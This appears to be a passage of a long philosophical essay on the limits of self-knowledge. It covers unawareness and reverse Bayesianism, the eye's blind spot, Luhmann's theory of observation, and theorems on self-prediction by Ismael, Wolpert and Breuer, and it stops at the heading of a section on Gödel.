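Bayes' rule does not cover the case where an agent becomes aware of a new event, because the agent had assigned no probability to the event or its negation and so has nothing to update. This differs from giving the event probability zero, which means being certain that it will not happen. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that the agent should keep the relative likelihoods of the events it already knew about. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) illustrates the rule with an agent who thinks *p* twice as likely as not-*p*, and then becomes aware of a second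 proposition *q*. The agent could assign 3/6 to "*p* and *q*" and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. The combinations with *p* then total 4/6 and those without it 2/6, so *p* is still twice as likely as not-*p*.

The rule also works when an agent has set aside some probability for the unknown, as with a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose an agent drawing balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. After drawing a green ball, the agent can leave the probabilities of red and blue unchanged and divide the remaining 1/4 between green and colours still unseen, though the rule doesn't determine the split. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their approach to agents who expect such discoveries, have beliefs about how likely they are, and assign a value to outcomes that nobody can yet describe.

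Schipper doubts that an agent should always keep its old ratios, since it formed them in a state space that turned out to be incomplete. Suppose Ann thinks the bridge is as likely to jam as not, and then hears about football for the first time. If she keeps the old ratio, a jam must still have probability 1/2, although the idea of a crowd driving to a stadium is a reason to raise it. A defender of the old ratios could reply that the rule of keeping them covers only her learning that matches exist, not her learning that they attract traffic. But an agent often learns of a new idea and why it matters at the same time.

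In Schipper's own example, an agent is 90 percent confident in the prior (1/2, 1/2), gives the other 10 percent to (2/3, 1/3), and always acts on whichever belief has the most weight. After it becomes aware of *q*, the first prior has ten equally good extensions with 9 percent each, but the second has a single extension with the full 10 percent. The agent therefore switches to the extension of the prior it thought unlikely. This depends on the agent picking one belief. If it had averaged over all of them, the probability of *p* would have stayed the same, because the total weight of each prior's extensions has not changed.

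### Rathke's theorem

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, claims that an agent cannot know whether it knows everything. He returns to a single state space and assumes only Truth and Monotonicity. Without Necessitation, *K*(Ω) may be smaller than Ω, and Rathke takes the states outside it, ¬*K*(Ω), to be those in which something escapes the agent's knowledge. His theorem is

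$$K\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing.$$

Truth implies that *K*¬*K*(Ω) lies inside ¬*K*(Ω). Since ¬*K*(Ω) is a subset of Ω, Monotonicity implies that *K*¬*K*(Ω) also lies inside *K*(Ω). ¬*K*(Ω) and *K*(Ω) have no state in common, so *K*¬*K*(Ω) is empty.

Rathke infers that the agent cannot tell whether ¬*K*(Ω) is empty, since reflecting on it yields the same empty result either way. In a two-stage version, an agent that learns a new event can look back and know that its earlier knowledge was incomplete. But the theorem applies again to its new state of knowledge, so the agent still cannot know whether its knowledge is now complete.

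The proof is correct, but the reading is doubtful. By Monotonicity, *K*(*E*) ⊆ *K*(Ω) for every event *E*, so an agent in a state outside *K*(Ω) knows no event. This is the same collapse that Dekel and colleagues found. ¬*K*(Ω) is therefore the event that the agent knows *nothing*, not that it is missing something. The theorem rules out knowing that one knows nothing, since anyone who knew that would know something. ¬*K*(Ω) is Sorensen's blindspot with Ω in place of rain: "some state or other is the true one, and Ann does not know it."

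The other half of the claim fails too if the agent also knows what it knows, a common assumption that Rathke doesn't make. Then in every state in *K*(Ω), the agent knows that it is in *K*(Ω), so it can tell that it is not in the supposedly undetectable situation.

Rathke drops Necessitation because he thinks it would give the agent full information about every state from the start. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) had already argued that Necessitation fails whenever an agent is unaware of something. But the axiom requires much less than full information. An agent that considers every state possible whatever happens satisfies *K*(Ω) = Ω, yet it knows only the event Ω, the least an agent can know under this axiom. Ann, in the first example, also satisfies Necessitation, and she knows that she doesn't know whether there is a match.

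An agent may also have inductive reasons to expect that something is missing. Suppose a road authority has logged the causes of 1,000 traffic jams, and 30 of those causes appear only once. If the authority removed an entry at random, there would be a 3 percent chance that its cause appeared in none of the other 999. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, therefore estimated in 1953 that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. The authority can make this estimate without imagining the new cause, but it must assume that the next jam will arise from the same process as the earlier ones.

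That gives probability, not the certainty the logicians wanted, and it covers only surprises that show up as new entries. A log of traffic jams could grow forever without listing the drivers who stay home because of a forecast, since they don't cause a jam.

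## An observer and the distinction it observes with

The human eye misses part of every scene. The fibres that carry its signals to the brain leave through a small area at the back, the optic disc, which has no light receptors. This leaves a blind spot more than five degrees wide, enough to hide a car 100 metres away. Yet someone who closes one eye and looks at a blank wall sees no hole in it.

### Finding the hole from inside

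*On Constructing a Reality*, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster (1973), describes how to find the eye's blind spot. The reader uses a page with a star and, about nine centimetres to its right, a black dot. They close the left eye, look at the star with the right, and slowly move the page closer and farther away. At a distance of 30 to 36 centimetres, the dot disappears and the paper there looks blank. As long as the eye stays on the star, the dot stays invisible even when the page moves sideways.

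Von Foerster pointed out that people see neither a dark patch nor an absence at the blind spot, and that a dark patch would itself be something seen. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), he wrote, "We do not see that we do not see." He called this a second-order deficiency and thought that only a second-order therapy could overcome it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that the brain has no need to fill the hole, because no part of it relies on signals from there. But in 2000 Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues found that cells in the part of monkeys' visual cortex that corresponds to the blind spot respond when a large pattern covers it. The brain therefore seems to do some filling in, though the wall would look unbroken on either account.

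The demonstration also shows that readers can find the gap using only the eye that has it, which von Foerster's slogan obscures. They could even trace the gap's outline by marking where the dot vanishes and reappears. To do this, they have to move the page, remember the dot, and assume that it still exists when they can't see it. It also helps to know where to look. The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the blind spot in the 1660s because he knew from dissections that the optic nerve enters the eye off-centre, and wondered what happened to light that fell there.

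Von Foerster's second case is harder to detect from the inside. Some people with a wound at the back of the brain recover quickly and notice no loss of vision. Weeks later they start to lose control of an arm or a leg. Tests find nothing wrong with their motor system, but a large part of their visual field is missing. The treatment is to blindfold them for a month or two, until they learn to rely on the sensors in their muscles and joints. Von Foerster commented, "if I see I am blind, I see". These patients had noticed only an effect of the gap in their vision, and a doctor had to find the cause.

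He also concluded, more boldly, that the environment we perceive is our own invention. The vanishing dot is poor evidence for that, because explaining why it vanishes assumes that the dot is still on the page.

### To indicate is to divide

The blind spot in the human eye is an accident of anatomy, and octopuses don't have one because their nerve fibres run behind the receptors. In *Laws of Form* (1969), the English logician George Spencer-Brown claimed that an observer of any kind must draw a distinction before indicating anything. For example, a blank sheet of paper has no inside to point to until someone draws a circle on it.

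He built a calculus from this idea with a single sign, which we can write as a pair of brackets. It has two laws:

$$()\,() = () \qquad\text{and}\qquad (()) = \text{blank}.$$

The first law is that indicating the same side twice is the same as indicating it once, and the second is that crossing a boundary twice leads back to the start. If we read the blank page as "false", brackets as "not", and signs side by side as "or", the first law becomes "true or true" is true, and the second becomes "not true" is false. Paul Cull and William Frank argued in 1979 that the whole system is ordinary Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false) in an obscure notation.

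Spencer-Brown also allowed an expression to contain itself, as in *f* = (*f*). On this reading, *f* is true exactly when it is false, so neither value works, as with the swap of yes and no in the diagonal argument. He proposed that *f* alternates between the two values over time, as an electric bell's circuit switches on and off because the bell's own movement keeps breaking it. This describes a process, but the equation still has no solution in true and false.

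In his notes, Spencer-Brown considers a physicist made of the same particles he describes. He argues that a world that sees itself in this way must first cut itself into a part that sees and a part that is seen, so "whatever it sees is only partially itself". The division alone does not prove this, because a self-printing program also has two parts and its output contains both. Spencer-Brown needs a further premise, for example that the part that sees never becomes the part that is seen.

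### Luhmann's argument

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a theory of society on Spencer-Brown's book, although he admitted that he had never tested the calculus technically. He set out the approach in a 1991 lecture, published in English as *System as Difference* (2006). Applied to a clerk who keeps the traffic log, his argument is as follows.

1. To observe something is to distinguish it from something else and indicate one side. A clerk who writes "jam" has separated jams from clear roads and picked the jam.
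2. Nobody can use both sides at once. An entry that read "jam or clear" would be true every day and would tell nobody anything.
3. The entry is about the road. It does not indicate the distinction between jams and clear roads, which the clerk is using to make it.
4. Someone can indicate that distinction later, for instance by remarking that the office records jams but not accidents. This remark uses another distinction, between kinds of record.
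5. The remark does not indicate its own distinction either, so the same holds for it.

The fourth step is what Luhmann calls second-order observation, which means observing how someone observes. One of his examples is the economics of Adam Smith and David Ricardo, which described society in terms of market laws and profit rates. According to Luhmann, nobody noticed at the time that this description was tied to the position of the capitalist. Later sociologists could notice it because they sorted descriptions by the social position of the people who gave them.

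The same applies to a system's view of its surroundings. Luhmann defines a system as the difference between itself and its environment. He says that a society or a mind draws this distinction again within itself when it separates its statements or thoughts from what they are about. An outside observer draws its own distinction between the system and its environment, and may see things around the system that the system cannot register.

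### A court that rules on its own ruling

A court sorts acts into legal and illegal. Suppose it fines a driver for parking on a bridge, and the driver asks whether it is legal to sort acts this way. If the court answers yes, it relies on the distinction that the driver has questioned. The answer is consistent, but a court set up by usurpers would give the same one, so the driver can't use it to tell a legitimate court from theirs.

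The driver can appeal. A higher court can check whether the judge had the authority to hear the case, and a constitutional court can compare the parking law with the constitution. Each check relies on a further rule, and eventually there is no further rule to rely on. The United States Constitution was arguably illegal under the rules in force when it was written. It was to take effect once nine states had ratified it, but the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to agree to any change.

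*Justice, amnesty, and the strange lessons of 1945* (2010) connects the problem with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that no science can justify itself on its own terms. In *Economics of Gift*, Teubner says that Luhmann and the philosopher Jacques Derrida agreed that nobody can show that the original division into legal and illegal is itself legal. But Derrida kept returning to this paradox, while Luhmann studied how lawyers work in spite of it. Lawyers draw new distinctions, such as the one between making laws and applying them, which move the problem to where it causes less trouble for a while.

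The usual solution is to declare the sorting itself lawful. In *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?* (2008), the translation of a 1992 lecture, Luhmann describes a case where he thinks this fails. A police officer has captured the leader of a terrorist group and could presumably save many lives by torturing him. In the last version of the case, the group has a nuclear bomb. German constitutional law protects human dignity without exception, so the legal answer is simple. But Luhmann suggests that one could say here that it is unjust to distinguish between just and unjust at all. He does not say what the officer should do. As a sociologist, he treats norms as facts, since he defines them as expectations that people keep even when others disappoint them. He can therefore describe the law's distinction from outside, using his own distinction between expectations that people revise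 and those they refuse to revise.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had given a less dramatic account in 1961. Judges use an ultimate rule to decide which other rules are valid, and Hart thought it a mistake to ask whether this rule is valid too. It would be like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. If he is right, the court has not overlooked any legal fact. People can still ask whether officials accept the ultimate rule, a sociological question, and whether they ought to, a moral one, but the court can't settle either by applying the rule.

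### What the argument leaves standing

Luhmann's five steps show at most that every observation leaves something out, not that some distinction is left out of every observation. The fourth step even suggests that there is no such distinction, because a later observer can indicate whatever an earlier one left out. This gap moves whenever anyone looks for it, unlike the eye's blind spot, which stays at the optic disc.

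Even the claim about single acts needs care. Von Foerster's *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995) includes a puzzle in which the reader has to complete the sentence "This sentence has … letters". The given words contain 22 letters, so "thirty-one", which has nine, makes the sentence true, as does "thirty-three", which has eleven. A sentence can therefore state a fact about itself without help from a later one. Luhmann could reply that the sentence still does not indicate the distinction between letters and other marks, which anyone counting letters has to use.

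A harder case for Luhmann is someone who divides everything into distinctions and things that are not distinctions. That division is itself a distinction, so it belongs among the distinctions. Luhmann's general claim about observation also covers the distinction he used to make it. Whether his third step holds depends on what "indicate" means. If indicating a distinction only requires using a general term that covers it, the step is false. If it requires the observer to single the distinction out and attend to it, the step may well be true, but it is then a claim about how much an observer can attend to at once.

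### Habermas and the theory that includes itself

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had been debating Luhmann since they published a book together in 1971. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), he objected that Luhmann had simply replaced the knowing subject of older philosophy with a system. He argued that this reduces reason to whatever helps a system maintain itself and leaves nobody with a standpoint from which to call a whole society unreasonable. *Before the Law* dates the controversy's turn towards the sociology of law to the same period. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas added that the theory makes it hard to see how law, politics and the economy could understand one another if each uses only its own code, even though people discuss all three in ordinary language and can ask each other for reasons.

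This matters for the blind-spot problem because a second observer is useful only if they can correct the first. The parked driver wants to show the court that it has drawn the line in the wrong place, not just have a sociologist note which distinction it uses, and that requires a standard both sides share. Luhmann's account explains well how a second observer can see what the first misses, but not nearly as well why the first should change their mind.

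A related objection is that the theory exempts itself. If every observer has a blind spot, it is unclear from what position Luhmann could see this about all of them. He replied that he claims no such position. Any theory of society is part of the society it describes, and sociologists can only adopt the attitude of outside observers, "who we can never be in reality". To avoid a paradox, he separates what a system observes about itself from what someone else observes about it. He conceded that this move is logically disreputable, but added that logicians make it too whenever they escape a paradox by moving to a higher logical level.

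The reply shows that he is not being inconsistent, but it gives no reason to accept the theory, because a false theory can also apply to itself. For example, "All theories are written in English" is false, even though it is itself written in English.

### Is experience the blind spot of science?

Some philosophers think science has a gap of the other kind, one that does not move. Michel Bitbol, a French philosopher of physics, argues that scientists reach objective knowledge by keeping only what holds for every observer, and so leave out the lived experience they all start from. In his article *Is Consciousness Primary?* (2008), he claims that experience comes first in life and in method, because every measurement is something that somebody experiences. He does not conclude that the world is made of consciousness. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher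 Evan Thompson develop a similar view in *The Blind Spot* (2024).

Temperature is one of Frank, Gleiser and Thompson's main examples. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer shows the same reading to everyone. Scientists began with felt heat and cold, moved on to thermometers, and ended with the motion of molecules. At each stage they gained agreement by leaving out more of how the water feels. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson accept this, but object when people forget where the concept came from, treat the moving molecules as the only reality, and then wonder how feelings could exist.

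If they are right, the limit is stronger than anything in Luhmann's argument, because every scientific description would leave out experience. A second forecaster can record the colour of the cars, but another scientist could not supply the missing experience, because turning experience into objective data removes it.

Dennett had long opposed claims like this. He thought scientists could collect what people say about their experience, treat it as data about how things seem to them, and then explain why they say it. With the star and the dot, for example, they can use the anatomy of the eye to predict the distance at which people will report that the dot has gone. Bitbol's position suggests the reply that a report is already an object anyone can read, and that readers know what "the dot has gone" means only because they have seen things disappear.

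Other critics accept that a theory of pain does not hurt, but they don't consider this a defect, because a theory need not share the properties of what it describes, just as a theory of storms is not wet. On this view, science leaves out the *having* of an experience, which is not a kind of knowledge. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that science does leave out some knowledge. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. David Lewis replied in 1988 that she gains no new information, only new abilities, such as recognising red and imagining it. Jackson later gave up the argument.

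Lewis's reply that Mary merely acquires a skill is hard to accept. In her room, she could wonder whether red looks like *this* or like *that*, and seeing a tomato would seem to settle the question. But even if Mary does learn something, the name "blind spot" fits experience badly. People didn't notice the hole in their vision until Mariotte looked for it, while nobody has to discover that water feels warm. Scientists are aware of their experience all day and can identify it as the missing item. They still dispute whether they know something about it that no description could contain.

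## A predictor of its own behaviour

A person or machine that leaves its own next action out of a forecast can't observe what it left out, because the action hasn't happened yet. Scientists who leave felt warmth out of a theory, by contrast, can still feel it by putting a hand in warm water. Since 1950, philosophers, economists and physicists have asked when a forecaster could have included its own next action.

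### Popper's calculator and MacKay's breakfast

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future states, even if it obeys Newton's laws exactly. Izolda Takács reports that he derived this from Gödel's work. Popper also gave a less technical argument, which he named after the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life. A machine that keeps a complete record of its actions must also record the act of recording, so the record keeps falling further behind. A program that prints its own text avoids this only because the text doesn't change while the program runs.

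Reviewing Popper's 1982 book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted as reasonable the argument that no calculator can predict its own future. Suppose a machine will spend tomorrow factoring a large number. To predict the factors today, it would have to find them today. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper applied the same idea to science, holding that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. Partial predictions are still possible. The machine can predict that it will be factoring tomorrow, that it will finish by noon, and that the factors will multiply to the original number.

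Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a different argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of someone's brain at breakfast and calculates that this person will choose porridge over prunes. If the scientist keeps quiet, the prediction may well come true. But if the person hears the prediction and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist described, so the calculation no longer applies.

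The scientist could try to allow for this by looking for a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it. MacKay replied that the same prediction might be incorrect if the person did not believe it, so they would make no mistake by rejecting it. Anyone who rejects a correct prediction of an eclipse, however, is wrong. MacKay concluded that a choice is open to the person making it in a way that an eclipse is not. But the scientist's undisclosed prediction was still right. The argument shows that the outcome depends on what the person believes about it, but the outcome could still be fully determined.

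### Time, influence and contradiction

Popper's and MacKay's arguments concern different obstacles. The main obstacle for Popper's machine is time, because running a copy of itself gets it to the answer no sooner. A shortcut removes this obstacle. For example, a chess program with a limit of ten seconds per move can predict that it will move within ten seconds without working out which move it will make.

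MacKay's problem is that the prediction changes what it predicts. The bridge forecaster faces this every morning and can still publish a correct forecast of 0.6. But if a system contradicts every prediction it receives, no prediction announced to it can come true, however fast or well informed the predictor is.

The philosopher Michael Scriven combined these obstacles in 1965. He imagined someone who wants to be unpredictable and has all the predictor's information. This person works out what the predictor will predict, then does something else. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and this person could finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's calculation, and if each needs a minute longer than the other, they cannot both finish, however much time they have.

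*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) avoids this reply by making the predictor reveal its prediction. Its example is a box with a red and a green light. The box flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives "red". Such a box can be programmed in a few lines of code. The predictor has unlimited time, because the box doesn't flash until it receives the prediction.

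An engineer can predict the colour this box will flash by keeping the prediction in a sealed envelope. If the predictor is going to announce green, the engineer writes "red". The predictor may know as much as the engineer. Suppose its rule is to announce green whenever it can't find an announcement that will come true. It can work out that it will announce green, conclude that the box will flash red, and print "red" on a sheet of paper that the box never reads. So the predictor can know the colour, but it can't announce the right colour to the box.

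### How many responses are contrary

A system with two possible outputs can respond to a prediction of its own output in four ways.

| Response | Output if told "yes" | Output if told "no" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Always no | no | no | "no" |
| Do as predicted | yes | no | both |
| Do the opposite | no | yes | neither |

A prediction that comes true after the system hears it is a fixed point of the response. Only "do the opposite" has none. With *n* possible outputs, each of the *n* predictions can lead to any of *n* outputs, which makes *n*<sup>*n*</sup> response functions. To have no fixed point, a function must answer every prediction with one of the other *n* − 1 outputs. The share of functions that do this is

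$$\frac{(n-1)^n}{n^n}=\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^n.$$

This is 25 percent for two outputs, about 30 percent for three and about 35 percent for ten. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* takes this to be the expected share of inputs on which a "generic" system defeats every possible model of itself. The paper concludes that any sufficiently complex self-modelling system has a gap in its self-knowledge that nothing can remove.

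The formula is correct, but it assumes that all response functions are equally likely, which need not be true of real systems. A pocket calculator that multiplies 7 by 8 displays 56 whatever anyone has predicted, so none of its responses are contrary, whereas all of them are for the box with the two lights. The paper supports its formula with simulations of artificial response functions and a small trial on Gemma-2-2B, a language model. But a quarter is not a minimum for every system, because a system that ignores predictions, or does what was predicted, can predict itself perfectly.

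On the same assumption, the average number of fixed points is exactly one, however many outputs there are, because each of the *n* possible predictions comes true with probability 1/*n*. Functions with several fixed points offset those with none. When a function has several, the predictor can choose which prediction to make true.

### Forecasts that survive publication

The box has no option between red and green. If a predictor can announce a probability or a percentage instead, some value in between will often remain correct after the announcement. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for economic predictions, such as the price of a crop. Learning agents can also use randomised answers for questions about themselves.

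Let *f*(*p*) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets when the published forecast is *p*, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If a forecast of 0 or 1 comes true, it is a fixed point. Otherwise the result is above the forecast when *p* is 0 and below it when *p* is 1. If *f* is continuous, so that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the result must equal the forecast for some *p* in between.

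Suppose that some supporters stay at home when their candidate looks safe, and that *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. The forecast comes true when

$$p=0.8-0.5p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.8}{1.5}\approx 0.533.$$

A pollster could also find this number by repeated correction on paper. Publishing 60 percent would produce 50 percent, publishing 50 would produce 55, publishing 55 would produce 52.5, and so on. These corrections form the kind of endless regress that MacKay suggested a scientist would fall into by trying to allow for a prediction's effect. But each is half the size of the one before, so they converge on a definite number. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, also rejects the claim that a prediction can't allow for someone learning it, and points out that the claim contradicts established results in control engineering.

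If voters react more strongly, repeated correction can fail even though a fixed point exists. With *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the pollster's forecasts would alternate between 60 and 40 percent forever, although a forecast of 50 percent would come true.

For several candidates, the same result follows from L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves some point fixed. The theorem guarantees that the point exists, but finding it can be hard. With a single number, the pollster can keep halving the interval that contains the fixed point and locate it to within a millionth in twenty steps. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* notes that with many numbers the problem is PPAD-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

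An election may not meet the argument's conditions. Votes come in whole numbers, as the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982, so *f* can't be strictly continuous. If a million voters respond smoothly, the forecast will miss by only a vote or so. But voters may respond only to the name of the predicted winner. If a candidate then gets 45 percent whenever the forecast is above 50 percent, and 55 percent otherwise, no forecast comes true, for the same reason as in Oakes's example of rain. The pollster also has to know *f*, but nobody can try out several forecasts on the same voters because an election happens only once. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore show only that forecasters who can predict an event correctly in private, and who know how the public will react, can usually predict it correctly in public.

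### Laplace's intelligence and the box

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence knowing every force in nature and the position of every body could calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to tell the box which light it would flash. Takács concludes that determinism contradicts itself, because it requires a perfect predictor to exist and none can.

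Ismael denies that determinism implies such a predictor. Determinism requires only that the *total* state of the world fixes what happens next. In Newton's physics, someone inside the world could collect facts for ever without learning that nothing else exists, and one more body might change the result. The point is even clearer in Einstein's special relativity, where what happens on a bridge at noon tomorrow may depend on a burst of radiation that is now twenty light-hours away, and nothing that has reached the Earth yet reveals it.

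That explains why nobody inside the world can predict everything, but not why prediction fails for the box. A predictor that knew every relevant fact about a shielded box on a table would still predict its behaviour wrongly. Ismael attributes this to interference. Every causal route from the past to the flash passes through the announcement, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction first. Once it does, it has a reason to change the prediction, but any new prediction would also be wrong.

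Interference can also work in the predictor's favour. Suppose a predictor that displays its answers on a screen is asked, "Is the answer about to appear on this screen 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. If we replace "no" with "yes" in the question, either answer would be correct, so the predictor can choose the one whose effects it prefers.

Ismael thinks human decisions are like this second question. Other people need evidence to predict what someone will decide, but that person can settle the matter by deciding. She uses this to answer the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". The second statement expresses an intention, and on Ismael's account an intention is a prediction that helps make itself true.

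However, people most easily predict their decisions this way, and they don't always act on those decisions. Someone who has kept seven of their last ten resolutions to get up at six should probably not be certain that they will get up at six tomorrow. Ismael accepts this, and treats a decision as new information for forecasting one's own behaviour, weighted by how reliably one does what one decides.

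She also rejects a popular explanation of why people think they are free. The physicist Seth Lloyd argued that people generally have no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to decide. Ismael replies that speed doesn't matter, because someone whose fast simulation predicted porridge could see the result and order prunes. But they might also order the porridge because they like it. The ability to contradict a prediction makes self-prediction impossible only for someone who always uses it.

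### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert proved that every predictor inside a universe faces a question it cannot reliably answer, whatever the laws of that universe and even if no one designs a contrary box. Let *U* be the set of the universe's possible histories. An *inference device* consists of a setup *X*(*u*) and a yes-or-no conclusion *Y*(*u*). Both are functions of the history *u* because the device is part of that history. The setup includes the question, the data and any program that the device runs. The device *infers* a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct conclusion in every history that contains that setup.

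If a device is asked "Will your conclusion be no?", the correct answer is always the opposite of its conclusion, *Y*(*u*), so no setup can guarantee a correct conclusion. In Wolpert's more physical version, we take all the states of a deterministic universe at noon in which the device's screen shows "yes", and calculate what each will have become by midnight. We then ask the device whether the universe at midnight will be *outside* this set of midnight states. If the screen shows "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside the set, so the answer will be wrong even if the device's program contains the right one.

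The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum physics or any limit on computing power. It does not depend on the order of events either, so it also applies to devices that observe the present or retrieve records of the past.

Wolpert's result about two devices also requires them to be *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. If Ann and Bob each have one of two such devices, at most one of the devices can infer the other's conclusion.

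1. Ann could then ask hers whether Bob's will conclude yes. With the right setup, her device's conclusion always matches Bob's.
2. Bob could ask his whether Ann's will conclude no. With the right setup, his device's conclusion is always the opposite of Ann's.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. In that history the two conclusions would have to be the same and also opposite.

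The condition is necessary. If something about the world always made Bob's device match Ann's when hers was set to match his, and contradict hers when hers was set to contradict his, the contradiction would never arise and each could infer the other.

A device *strongly* infers another if it can also fix the other's setup, somewhat like a general-purpose computer running another computer's program on any chosen input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even without the extra condition. So a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

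Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this limit "always seemed pretty obvious to me", though he grants that it is often useful to spell out assumptions formally. The theorem also affects ordinary science less than that title suggests. Wolpert proves that for any quantity that can take at least two values, some possible device infers it, so no fact is out of reach for every possible device. Bob's device may be able to answer the question that Ann's cannot.

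### An instrument inside what it measures

Thomas Breuer's 1995 argument concerns an instrument that is part of the system it measures, such as a telescope used to measure the state of the whole universe. Unlike all the results above, it does not depend on a question or a machine that makes the predictor's answer false.

Suppose a world consists of three bits, the first of which is an instrument's pointer. The world has eight possible states, and in four of them, 000, 001, 010 and 011, the pointer reads 0. Someone who sees only the pointer can't tell which of the four is the actual state, and the same is true of the four in which it reads 1. An outside observer with three bits of memory could distinguish all eight. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem in general terms. If two states of the whole coincide in the instrument's part, the instrument can't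 distinguish them, and at least one such pair exists. In classical physics, such a pair exists because the instrument has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

The argument works only if at least two possible states of the whole give the same pointer reading. If the laws of this small world forced all three bits to be equal, only 000 and 111 could occur, and the pointer would reveal the whole state.

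An instrument can come close to this without special laws. Suppose a two-bit pointer copies the two bits outside it. This world has sixteen states, but only four can occur as long as the copying works, and each gives a different reading. A reading of 01 then identifies the complete state, including the pointer's own. But if the copying has failed, the pointer can read 01 when the outside bits are 11, so the reading can't show whether the instrument is working.

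*Undecidable classical properties of observers* uses a different argument to prove a similar limit, that no observer can perfectly observe all the properties of its own state. Whether an observer perfectly observes some property is itself a property of that observer. Someone else could test it, but the observer would then have to observe the test result, and could get that wrong too. In practice, laboratories deal with this by checking instruments against one another, so that a second thermometer can reveal a fault in the first, although it cannot reveal every fault of its own.

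Breuer's theorem also applies to quantum physics. An instrument can end up in a superposition with the particle it measures, so that their joint state combines several results. The instrument's part of this state looks the same as it would if the instrument had recorded one definite but unknown result. Breuer concluded that the instrument cannot observe from inside whether the superposition has collapsed. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* points out that the theorem doesn't determine how to calculate the instrument's part, so Breuer had to assume the usual rule. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* argues that an observer could learn more by examining repeated measurements one at a time than from their statistics. It also proposes a modified account of quantum states and claims that the theorem no longer applies to it.

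### What a self-model discards

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, derives a limit on self-models from much the same counting argument. A physical system can store information only in a limited number of stable states, each of which corresponds to a vast number of microscopic ones. For example, a memory cell may count as a 1 whether it holds 10,000 electrons or 10,003. Ignoring such differences is called coarse-graining. A self-model made of stored information therefore can't distinguish all the microscopic states its system might be in. Fagan adds that two states the self-model can't distinguish may develop differently, so the system can't always predict even its own large-scale future. He writes that both limits come from the physics of storage, "not from logical paradoxes".

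The first limit is hard to dispute. It resembles the earlier case of the 900 memory cells that could not record all 1,000, with electrons in place of cells. The second limit holds only if small differences grow, which Fagan's proof assumes. Engineers design digital chips to prevent that growth. Each cell returns to its normal level, so 10,000 electrons and 10,003 lead to the same next bit. As long as the design works, the stored bits and the inputs determine the next stored bits, and the discarded detail doesn't affect what the computer will print. Nerve cells may give less protection, since small random events may determine whether a cell close to its threshold fires. So coarse-graining always hides a system's exact physical state from its self-model, but it hides the system's future behaviour only if the hidden details affect that behaviour.

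Where small differences do grow, a system can trust its own predictions for only a limited time. If errors double every second, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the quantity itself in about ten seconds. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that no consistent reasoning system that works by mechanical rules can calculate this time for every deterministic environment in which errors grow exponentially. To do so, it would have to decide, for each length of time, whether its predictions stay within the allowed error from every possible starting state. The paper only sketches a proof, and its claim, like Rice's theorem, rules out only a single method that covers every case. A weather service deals with one atmosphere, and can estimate how many days ahead its forecasts are useful by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed.

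## A reasoner that proves theorems about itself

A weather service can find out how far to trust its forecasts by comparing them with the weather. A reasoner that proves theorems could try for a stronger guarantee, a proof that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. It would have to use those same rules in the proof, and logicians have shown since 1931 that this works only in part.

### Gödel's two theorems

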